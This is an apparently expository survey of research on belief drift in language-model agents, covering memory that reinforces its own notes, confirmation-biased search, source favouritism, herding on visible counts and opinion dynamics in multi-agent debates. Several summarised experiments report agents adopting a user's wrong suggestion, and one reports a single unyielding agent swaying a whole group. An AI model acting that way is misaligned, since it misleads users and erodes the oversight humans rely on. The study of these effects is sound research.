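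An agent's notes can go through the same process as training data. If the agent writes a new summary and deletes the originals, it replaces its data, as in the first bell curve example. It accumulates data only if it keeps the originals and continues to retrieve them. OpenClaw's ranking favours fresh and often-retrieved notes, which weakens the protection that accumulation provides. The ranking also acts as a selector.

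In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations of a pool of a million samples, 90% to 95% of them generated, using only the real ones would have given about 1,000 times as many effective samples. Developers can't reliably detect generated text on the web, but an agent's software can record where each note came from. It would have to label even the agent's summary of a human report as generated.

A model with fixed weights can also drift within a single long output. Ott gave deepseek-r1:8b a school-level question about the profit on a renovated house. The model reasoned sensibly at first, then drifted into nonsense as it continued from its own text. Ott calls this "context collapse". One example can't show how common it is.

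These numerical thresholds do not apply directly to agents, because an agent does not draw independent samples from a fitted curve. Its errors may also lean in one direction, as the caffeine agent's do. The theorem that any fixed share of fresh human data is enough would then not apply, and the example with the temperature of 0.5 would be a better guide. Agents also go through rounds much faster. A company that retrains its model once a year takes a century to complete 100 rounds, while an agent that rewrites its notes every hour takes about four days.

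Ott also points out that deployed models do not typically get worse from one version to the next, because developers test each version and are unlikely to release one that does worse. An agent's memory would need a similar test that compares new notes with outside evidence before they replace old ones.

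## What experiments find in single agents with memory and search

Researchers have tested the steps of the feedback loop on real agents, mostly one at a time. They have found strong evidence that reading changes an agent's beliefs, but mixed evidence on whether those beliefs affect what it searches for and whether its notes carry errors forward.

### Reading and talking change the answers

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and asked the same question again. Some questions asked for an opinion, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. Others asked the model to complete a task by choosing between options that each implied an opinion, such as plastic or reusable utensils. The researchers could therefore compare changes in what a model said with changes in what it did.

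In between, some models argued with another model for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or a risky user request. Others read up to 80,000 words on a political topic, or researched the topic on the web, before answering 51 political questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, first for stated beliefs and then for behaviour.

| Model | Debate | Assigned reading | Own research |
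|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Behaviour changed along with stated beliefs, but not equally often or over the same period. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its opinions, while GPT-5 changed its opinions more often. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, and behaviour kept changing for longer.

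These results do not fit a strict confidence radius. The models leaned progressive at the start, and conservative texts moved them more than progressive ones did, probably because the models had more room to move in that direction. A text seems to affect a model that reads it even if the text conflicts with the model's initial leaning. If so, an agent filters information mainly when it searches and decides what to open, and uncurated input that skips those steps has a good chance of influencing it. A short human report may still have less effect than a book, since longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts.

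The effect is also hard to trace to particular passages. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question from a few of the texts. On this selection, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether it read the full conservative texts, the texts without the 200 most relevant sentences, or only those 200 sentences. Each figure comes from only about 30 cases, but the results suggest that screening an agent's reading for statements about a topic would not reliably protect its beliefs on that topic.

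Stated beliefs moved least when the models chose their own reading. The models may have picked material they agreed with. Geng and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the models read much less text, because the research software collected short excerpts and summaries. Either way, the test could not have detected self-reinforcement, because it used a support-or-oppose question. An agent that reads only what it agrees with would give the same answer before and after, even if it had become much more certain.

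The percentages are also an imperfect measure of belief drift. A model that answers inconsistently will change some answers even without reading anything, and a change after a good argument may be a reasonable revision. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately afterwards, so how long they last is unknown.

### Testing a guess of one's own

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which shows that the guess was too narrow.

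In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models similar puzzles, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. Each model got 80 puzzles and could run up to 45 tests on each. For every test, the researchers recorded whether the proposed triple fitted the model's current guess.

All eleven models tested more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. The ratio of breaking to fitting tests ranged from 0.14, or about seven fitting tests for each breaking one, to 0.72. Models with a higher ratio generally solved more puzzles. Wason's 29 participants showed the same pattern, with an average ratio of 1.79 among those whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 among the rest.

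A preference for fitting tests can work when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because a fitting test can then get a "no" and expose the error, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. The rules in these puzzles were generally broad, which makes the strategy look worse than it would elsewhere. The preference also explains only part of the models' performance. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the puzzles instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

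The puzzles resemble the truth-seeker models in that every test got a true answer, whatever the agent believed. Agents still often failed to find the rule, because they chose which tests to run.

### Searching with someone else's guess

Web search gives an agent more ways to go wrong. It may fail to find the opposing evidence, find it but not open it, or read it and still answer wrongly. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured these failures separately. They wrote collections of 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events, so no model could know the answers from training. In one set of tests, three documents named the true author of a work and three later ones named someone else.

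The agent had eight tool calls to search, open documents and find the author. In half the runs compared here, the user also named an incorrect author, said they believed this was the right person but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows the effect of that remark in percentage points. "Opposing evidence" means documents that support the true answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Found opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence |
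|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed at the search stage. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. Because the search tool matched keywords, those queries brought up documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether Luna was looking for confirmation or just repeating the user's words, but it received the same evidence either way.

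Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often left them unopened. The other three models in the table opened them almost as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. When MiniMax opened opposing evidence, it named the wrong person in 45% of cases, compared with 23% when the user had made no suggestion.

Xiao and Yu detected no loss in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Agents that search therefore don't necessarily show the effect, and a measurement on one model is weak evidence about another.

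An agent's own beliefs are more relevant to the case of a self-curating agent. Another condition required the agent to state a hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain passed the paper's test for a real effect. The result counts against the idea that having a hypothesis is enough to make an agent search for confirmation.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because an agent asked about invented people has no basis for its first guess and little reason to keep it. A belief built up over months of notes might have more influence. The user's suggestion may also have worked because of trust in the user or a wish to agree, rather than attachment to a hypothesis. When the user suggested the right name, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Users' remarks therefore strongly influenced some agents, for better or worse, even when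 the user admitted to being unsure.

Past searches also influenced the agents. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu placed a record of ten earlier search steps, all pursuing a dead end, in the agent's context. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every case with no record, in 87% of cases after a neutral record of the same length, and in 23.5% after the dead-end record. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead-end record than after the neutral one, and MiniMax was unaffected.

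Telling the agents that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. Having the dead end in their context affected them, whoever had produced it. An agent that loads notes from an earlier session is in much the same position.

The order of the search results also had a large effect. When the first page listed a document for the wrong answer above one for the right answer, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often than when the order was reversed, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because agents given all the evidence also didn't need to use tool calls to open documents, but it still supports showing human reports to the agent directly and in full.

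### Favoured sources

Agents can also select evidence by its source, regardless of whether it agrees with their beliefs. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve mostly small models pairs of news stories, papers or products with equivalent content but different source names. Several models consistently favoured certain sources, and those with strong preferences largely preferred the same ones.

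Some of the models' preferences were sensible, such as choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others made less sense. Some models favoured outlets with fewer followers, and some judged an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in agents that ran their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They checked which of the user's requirements each result met and rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position. All twelve models favoured some sites and avoided others, even among results that met the same requirements. For example, all of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

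In some pairs, one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time with the sites reversed and 19% of the time with two neutral sites. Swapping the labels on the same items also changed how often agents chose them, so the name itself has an effect.

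A site's reputation can indicate things the user didn't list, such as reliable delivery, so not every such choice is an error. The preference is a concern for belief drift because it doesn't depend on the agent's current belief and is similar across models. Agents from different companies could all neglect the same sites, and comparing their conclusions would not reveal it. An agent might also rank an accurate report low because the person who wrote it is unknown.

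The agents in these experiments preferred a source because of its name, not because it agreed with them, so the experiments do not measure β in Zheng and Porter's model.

### Rules that return after deletion

An agent's memory can hold records of what happened, conclusions drawn from those records, or both. *More Memory, Worse Agents* compares these options in simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Three models each did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, updating their memories as they went, and then attempted new tasks.

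| What the agent keeps | Average success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules drawn from experience | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records of actions and results | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

In the last version, called Anti-Persistence, the agent can use its records to write advice for the current task. It then discards the advice and starts the next task from the records again. The method also learns which kind of advice works best, which could explain some of its lead.

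A narrower comparison isolates the effect of storing the advice. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept the advice for later tasks. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the advice also improved shopping results, by 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

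Stored rules were still better than no memory on average, so the "worse" in the title is relative. Llama-4-Scout came closest to a downward spiral when it had both records and rules. Its success rate fell in later rounds and ended at 7.2% on the science tasks, below the 9.4% it achieved without memory.

A bad rule can do harm simply by staying in memory, so poor results from stored rules do not show that bad rules lead to more bad rules. To look for this effect, the researchers flagged a rule if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. For each new rule, they then traced which older rules had been in the agent's context when it produced the records the new rule was based on. In most of the six settings, new rules that traced back to a flagged rule were flagged more often than other new rules, by up to 55 percentage points.

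This is consistent with reproduction, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. An agent that keeps retrieving certain rules on hard tasks will fail more often with those rules and with any new rules it draws from the same tasks. In a controlled test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered the success rate from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task, while useful rules raised it to 40%.

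Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory leaves behind the records of what the agent did while using it, along with any later rules based on those records. To remove the error's effects, the software would have to track which rules the agent was using when it made each record.

Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results, and a rule that looks sound to a reviewer can still be wrong for the next task. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule, success with a rules-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on shopping tasks. But adding those approved rules to the Anti-Persistence agent lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

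### Keeping the alternatives

Another approach is to store conclusions without committing to one. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service. If it writes down that the service has failed, it stops using it and never finds out that the service was only busy. Their system stores both explanations, each with a confidence p between 0 and 1. New evidence of strength Δ for an explanation raises its confidence to

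1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99.

If the evidence supports a rival explanation instead, p drops to 0.25.

Suppose the caffeine agent believes "caffeine is risky" with confidence 0.70 and keeps finding articles that it rates at Δ = 0.5. One article raises its confidence to 0.85, and five raise it to the maximum. The formula treats each article as independent evidence, so it counts a study five times if five articles report it. This could make self-reinforcing beliefs worse in an agent that chooses what it reads.

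The drop to 0.25, by contrast, means that one report the system recognises as supporting a rival conclusion undoes any number of confirmations. This gives uncurated human input far more weight than its share of the material, but a single false report can undo the confirmations just as easily. Much therefore depends on how well the language model judges what a report supports and how strongly, and Liao and colleagues note that its estimates can be inaccurate.

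In tests on household tasks, the full system succeeded 59.9% of the time. When it kept only the likeliest conclusion, success fell to 28.7%, not much above the 22.4% without memory. When it kept all the conclusions but hid the confidence values from the agent, success was 51.8%. About three quarters of the gain over keeping one conclusion therefore came from showing the agent the alternatives. On questions about long conversations, by contrast, most of the gain depended on the confidence values.

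Storing a single conclusion is not necessarily as damaging in other designs. ReadAgent, an older system that assigns no probabilities, scored 54.0% on the household tasks.

Liao and colleagues also tested correction. They took 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high in memory and the right one was not among the retrieved entries, then supplied ten observations, a random mix of correct and misleading ones. Their system corrected the error nearly twice as often as a memory that stores single conclusions. Because the experimenters chose the observations, the test shows how the memory responds to contrary evidence once it arrives, but an agent acting on the wrong conclusion might never have looked for that evidence.

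### Instructions that change the search

A developer can also tell an agent to look for evidence against its view. Xiao and Yu tried two such instructions on agents after the user had suggested a wrong answer. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows how much each instruction changed accuracy, in percentage points, next to the original loss.

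| Model | Loss from the wrong suggestion | Search for counter-evidence | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to search for counter-evidence worked better for every model in the table. This makes sense for models whose searches had missed the opposing documents, because an agent can't read both sides if its search results show only one. GLM-5's improvement is harder to explain, because it was already opening the opposing documents and continued to do so about as often, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points. Perhaps the instruction changed how it weighed what it read.

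When instructed to search for opposing evidence, MiniMax opened it 7 points more often but became less accurate, so more exposure to opposing views is not a safe substitute for checking the answers. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory, and the instructions need testing on each model before anyone relies on them.

In the number puzzles, Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two techniques that had helped people. In the first, they told the model to take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In the second, they asked it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned step by step, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first technique and 57% with the second. Among the five that didn't, the first technique raised average success from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

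Training can make a model keep the habit without the instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed while thinking in opposites, and it then solved more puzzles without being told to think that way. It also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. Given up to five further attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems in a 2025 competition, up from 33% before the training. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was too small to rule out chance.

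Source preferences respond less predictably to instructions. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore these preferences was largely ineffective. Song and colleagues had more success with two methods: supplying missing information about a source, and prompting against the specific assumptions that models make when that information is missing. An operator who wants an agent to take reports from unknown people seriously could therefore state how each person knows what they report.

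### What remains untested

None of these studies varied the share of uncurated human input, so they don't show whether 1%, 10% or 50% would be enough. Most also test only part of the loop. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs before and after a single task, and Xiao and Yu's agents had at most twelve tool calls. Liao and colleagues built the memory for their household tasks once, from expert demonstrations, before the agent started work.

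*More Memory, Worse Agents* comes closest to a complete loop, with the results of 500 practice tasks fed back into the agent's memory. But the researchers chose the tasks, and the agent learned after each one whether it had succeeded. An agent following a debate about caffeine chooses its own questions and isn't told whether its answers are right. The stored rules were also about how to complete tasks, so the experiment could not show whether an agent's views on an open question become narrower.

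A direct test would let agents follow open questions for several hundred cycles, with their own searches and notes, while the software adds a fixed share of human reports that they cannot skip. Different groups of agents would receive different shares, including none. To measure error, researchers would include questions whose answers they know but the agents cannot look up. They would also include questions on which good evidence supports a range of views, to measure whether the agents' views narrow. Another group would receive randomly chosen documents instead of human reports, to check whether any benefit comes from variety alone, which could be supplied at lower cost without people.

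Researchers could measure some of the quantities in the models without a long experiment. They could give an agent documents at various distances from its current belief and measure how far each one moves it, which would show whether anything like a confidence radius exists. They could estimate the bias δ by comparing the material the agent selects in one cycle with what it believed beforehand. The worked calculation would then give a first estimate of the human share that agent needs.

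## Do groups of language models behave as the opinion models say?

Many of the results so far depend on agents ignoring opinions far from their own. The experiments on single agents gave little sign of this once a text had reached the language model. Groups of agents offer a more direct test, because researchers can record every opinion in every round and compare how it changes with what an opinion model predicts.

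### Debates without a confidence radius

In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) had language models debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. They had no scientific answer to rely on. An earlier version of the study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. Each population had 140 copies of a small model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, with opinions from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each interaction, one agent argued for its opinion. Another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and changed its own opinion by at most one point.

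Under bounded confidence, a population split between opinions 0 and 6 stays split unless the radius covers the whole scale. The language model populations instead converged on agreement with the statement when about half the agents started at each end and none in between. Mistral agents accepted opinions that agreed with the statement almost every time, whatever their own opinion. Llama agents did much the same, but they also accepted opinions that disagreed with the statement 28% to 98% of the time, depending on the two opinions involved.

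The agents still favoured some opinions over others. Mistral agents were more likely to accept an opinion the more it agreed with the statement under discussion. When opinions started evenly spread, both models' populations ended up agreeing with the statement, whether it said the ship was the same or different. The wording of a question can therefore act like the steady bias of the caffeine agent. An operator could check for this by also asking the question in reverse.

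This bias took Mistral populations to the agreeing side even from a start where 101 of the 140 agents strongly disagreed and none was above "mildly disagree". They cannot have got there by moving towards each other, so presumably agents rejected opinions below their own and moved away from them. Llama populations with the same start stayed on the disagreeing side, so the pull towards agreement is not universal.

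The agents often argued badly, for example by citing irrelevant facts. In the evenly spread debates, Llama agents still changed their opinions after 72% to 75% of such arguments. This doesn't show that bad arguments persuade better than good ones, because the agents accepted most opinions anyway.

Other experiments found something closer to a filter, with agents responding more to some messages than to others. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Llama-3.1-8B tried to strengthen the beliefs of another copy, which was playing a survey respondent. Beliefs that the second agent already considered important strengthened more than those it considered unimportant, and related beliefs shifted with them. Messages about the unimportant beliefs still had some effect, so this is at most a gradual preference for agreeable input. *Hidden Anchors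 in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) cites work by Chuang and colleagues in which groups of agents split into camps only when the prompt told them to show confirmation bias.

A filter could also operate later, when the agent decides what to forget. *Filter bubbles in an agent-based model where agents update their worldviews with LLMs*, by Lorenz and Gunes, proposes a simulation in which a language model makes that decision. In their one trial prompt, GPT-4o was given 25 political statements as its memory, agreed with a new one, and dropped the one that fitted least well. One prompt proves little, but an agent that listens to everyone and then forgets what doesn't fit could become as narrow as one that never listened. This is the kind of loss described in the worked calculation, and it can't be detected in short debates.

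### Leaving the range of opinions

Under the averaging rules, including the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a group's opinions always stay within the range they started in. When each opinion is a set of probabilities for several answers, that range is the convex hull of the starting opinions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Pokharel and Dantu found that some groups of language models move outside the range of their starting opinions. Three copies of a model read the same symptoms and gave probabilities for their five most likely diagnoses from a list of 42 diseases. In each of five more rounds, every copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any copy's starting probability.

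To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a term for an internal belief bᵢ, which they call a hidden anchor:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α[xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ[bᵢ − xᵢ(k)]

Here xⱼ is the neighbour's opinion. The model reduces to DeGroot averaging when βᵢ = 0, and to the Friedkin–Johnsen model when the internal belief bᵢ equals the agent's starting opinion. But bᵢ can also differ from the starting opinion. Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 and have an internal belief of 0.95, with β = 0.34. Each round moves them 34% of the remaining distance to 0.95, so after five rounds they are at 0.91.

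Nobody can observe bᵢ directly, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated it from some runs and used the estimates to predict others. In the table, a fit of 1 would be a perfect prediction of the round-to-round changes, and a negative fit is worse than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Fit of DeGroot averaging | Fit with a hidden anchor | Correct final diagnosis |
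|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.44 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | −0.94 | 57% |

The hidden anchor clearly improved the predictions only for Llama. The estimated pull toward this anchor was about equally strong in all three models, from 0.34 to 0.36, but only Llama's internal beliefs were far from its first answers. Llama was also the least accurate, so a strong internal belief does not show that a model is right.

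The agents may also have left the range because they counted a neighbour's agreement as new evidence, which would make an agent more confident than it or its neighbour had been. That is correct when the evidence is independent. If two doctors start at even odds on a diagnosis and separate evidence makes each 60% sure, together they should be about 69% sure. In this experiment it would be a mistake, because the agents were copies of one model reading the same symptoms.

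If the internal belief is real, it limits what human input can do. If a person who always reports h replaces the neighbour, the agent settles at (αh + βb)/(α + β). For each new opinion to be a weighted average, α can be at most 0.66 when β is 0.34, so at least 34% of the gap between the person's view and the internal belief remains, even if the person repeats the report for more rounds.

### Small distortions that add up

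*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes agents whose pull to a starting opinion is part of the software. The software stores each agent's belief b as a probability outside the language model. One model call puts the speaker's belief into words. A second call reads the words and returns a number e for how strongly they support the position. A fixed rule then updates the listener:

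b′ = b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b)

with η = 1/n and ρ = κ(1 − γ)/n. Here b₀ is the agent's initial belief, κ is the strength of its prior, γ is the fraction of earlier evidence it retains at each step, and n is the total weight of prior and evidence after the update. Every update is exactly a Friedkin–Johnsen step, because the new belief is a weighted average of the old one, the message and the initial belief. Since the designers chose this rule, the experiment can't show whether language models follow it by themselves. It does show what happens to a group when the pull is weak.

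Twenty agents, whose beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start, discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. When the agents had almost no prior (κ = 0.1), they always reached consensus, though sometimes away from the middle.

| Model | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The town was invented, so the models had little reason to prefer either side. The errors arose when one call wrote a message and another read it. For instance, when a Claude speaker held a belief of 0.35, listeners read it as 0.24. The GPT models exaggerated in both directions, so their errors largely cancelled, but Claude's and Llama's errors mostly went the same way and built up.

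The caffeine agent's arithmetic applies here too. If messages arrive too low by d on average, each one pushes the belief down by ηd, and the prior pulls it back by ρ times its distance from b₀. The two effects balance when the belief is d/(κ(1 − γ)) from b₀. With γ = 0.7, as in the experiment, and a distortion of 0.01, the group would settle 0.33 from its starting point if κ = 0.1, but only 0.002 if κ = 16. A strong prior limits the drift caused by distortion, but it would also keep the group near a wrong starting belief.

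The prior's pull also lasts only if agents forget old evidence. If they keep all the evidence they hear (γ = 1), the prior's share of the total weight after t messages is κ/(κ + t). In 20 rounds with 19 other speakers, an agent hears 380 messages, and the share of even a κ = 16 prior falls to 4%. A person who briefs an agent only at the start would lose influence in the same way unless the software repeated the briefing or gave it a fixed weight.

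This rule also does not produce a critical share like the 9.8% in the model with two opinions. As the share of agents who never changed their minds grew from 5% to 40%, the rest moved further towards them, without a sudden jump.

### Following the count

In Music Lab, a 2006 experiment, people chose among unknown songs. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, some songs became hits partly by chance. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 13 language models and 48 new songs. For each model, 1,440 agents judged the songs independently. In 16 parallel runs of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in that run. Half of these runs also listed the most recommended songs first. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided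 which to recommend.

Without the counts, two random halves of the agents recommended almost the same songs, so the models had stable preferences as groups. With the counts visible, parallel runs of the same model diverged. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the independent judgments did, and this held for all 13 when the list was ranked. When agents saw only the counts, their recommendations departed from independent judgment about nine times as far as in Music Lab, by the researchers' main measure, and four times as far when the list was also ranked.

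Music Lab's participants recovered from many of these early accidents. In 15 of its 16 runs with visible counts, choices in the second half matched the independent ranking better than choices in the first half. With language models, the match improved in some runs and worsened in others, and the average change was near zero when the list was ranked. Recovery depends on whether people or agents like the better songs strongly enough to outweigh the influence of the counts.

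Models that scored higher on general tests followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, though even these models did not reliably correct themselves. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding, but making the models' output less random did not.

Hashemi and colleagues caution that the comparison with people is rough. Music Lab's participants listened to recordings and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics. Separating the effect of the task from differences between people and agents would require an experiment in which people do the agents' exact task.

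The counts act as a filter here, although the filter doesn't depend on the distance between opinions. An agent can't recommend a song it never opened, so a good song with a low count may not get another chance. In a memory ranking like OpenClaw's, a late human report would start at the same disadvantage, even if accurate. Collecting people's judgments before anyone sees the counts would avoid this.

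### Majorities and copies

Majorities have a similar effect in discussions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a factual question. A panel of other models then judged the debate and discussed it. The researchers gave some panel members a true general belief about the topic and others a false one.

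In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and members in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. In panels of seven copies, minority members who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time.

Panels of seven drawn from five different models, with varied personas, did better than panels of copies. Correct minority members gave in 11.1% of the time, and wrong ones corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate among copies of one model amplified errors and often did worse on hard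 tests than a single model working alone.

A different model can therefore partly replace outside input, and it costs less than a person. But it would not correct faults that the models share, such as preferences for certain websites.

### One participant who does not yield

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matched discussions among agents across different tasks and several families of language models. In the model, as under plain averaging, a single participant who never yields can eventually win over a whole group of agreeable agents, even if they give it little weight. The paper's experiments confirmed that one such participant can have a very large influence.

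A well-informed person could hold a group near the truth in the same way, but would have to keep taking part.

Agents are harder for a manipulator to take over when they hold more firmly to their own priors or when the group is larger. But firmer priors make agreement harder, and larger groups cost more to run. Abedini and colleagues therefore let the weight agents give each other change during the discussion, so that a suspected manipulator loses influence. In their tests, this limited the damage while the group kept cooperating.

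A rule that lowered the weight of any participant who refused to change position would weaken human oversight, because it would also reduce the influence of a human expert who was right. An operator who has verified that a source is a knowledgeable person could give that source a fixed weight that the agents can't reduce.

### Groups of people and models together

All of this evidence comes from groups made up only of models or, in Music Lab, only of people. Experiments on groups that mix the two test more directly whether people can keep AI agents from drifting, but few have been done.

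Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed participants on a grid of 25 positions and asked whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Each participant saw statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. A new participant then took over the position for the next round, and the experiment ran for eight rounds. The grids contained only people, only copies of Grok 4 Fast, or an equal mix of the two.

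The researchers coded each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured the variance, which started near 1 and ended at 0.45 among people, an average of 0.36 among the models and 0.20 in the mixed group. Statements denying the harm disappeared from the mixed group. This narrowing may be welcome on a polarised platform, but people who are supposed to keep an agent's views broad should have the opposite effect.

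However, the differences could easily be due to chance. The human and mixed grids each ran only once, while the average for the models comes from 21 runs. The reported uncertainty of that average implies that single model runs typically differed from it by about 0.3, more than either the human or the mixed result did.

The instructions also matter because they asked participants to guess what the group would accept, so the experiment measured their sense of consensus more than their beliefs. When the models chose statements by their own opinion instead, the final variance was 0.57. Each person also contributed only once, so nobody could defend a position over several rounds as a stubborn agent does.

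Carro and colleagues also had people discuss a debate with two language models. The people's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after they read the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but either gain could have been due to chance. Each model had to argue for an assigned answer, so the experiment could not show whether the people changed the models' beliefs. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined the votes of groups of people who had judged the debate separately, weighting each vote by confidence.

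No study here varied the share of humans in a group. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) describes a larger experiment on the same kind of grid, with 879 people and GPT-4o writing stories, but its mixed groups were also half human. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of such research, lists varying the share and placement of AI participants among the experiments still to do. We therefore don't know whether 5% or 20% human input would keep a group of agents from drifting.

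### A weak filter and an uneven prior

There is little evidence that language models reading each other's messages follow a strict confidence radius, meaning that they ignore any opinion too far from their own. The finding that adding people to a stubborn group can reduce its following depended on agents behaving this way, so it is a poor guide to agents in open discussion. It may still apply to an agent that chooses what to read or keep in memory, because the group experiments chose which messages agents received and rarely tested long-term memory.

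The internal prior has better support, but its strength and position differ between models, and the best evidence that it can differ from an agent's starting opinion comes from a single model. Before relying on human input, an operator could ask an agent the same question many times without any notes or messages, then measure how far a fixed set of human reports moves the answer. If the answer returns to its old position after the reports stop, the agent needs a continuing supply of human reports.

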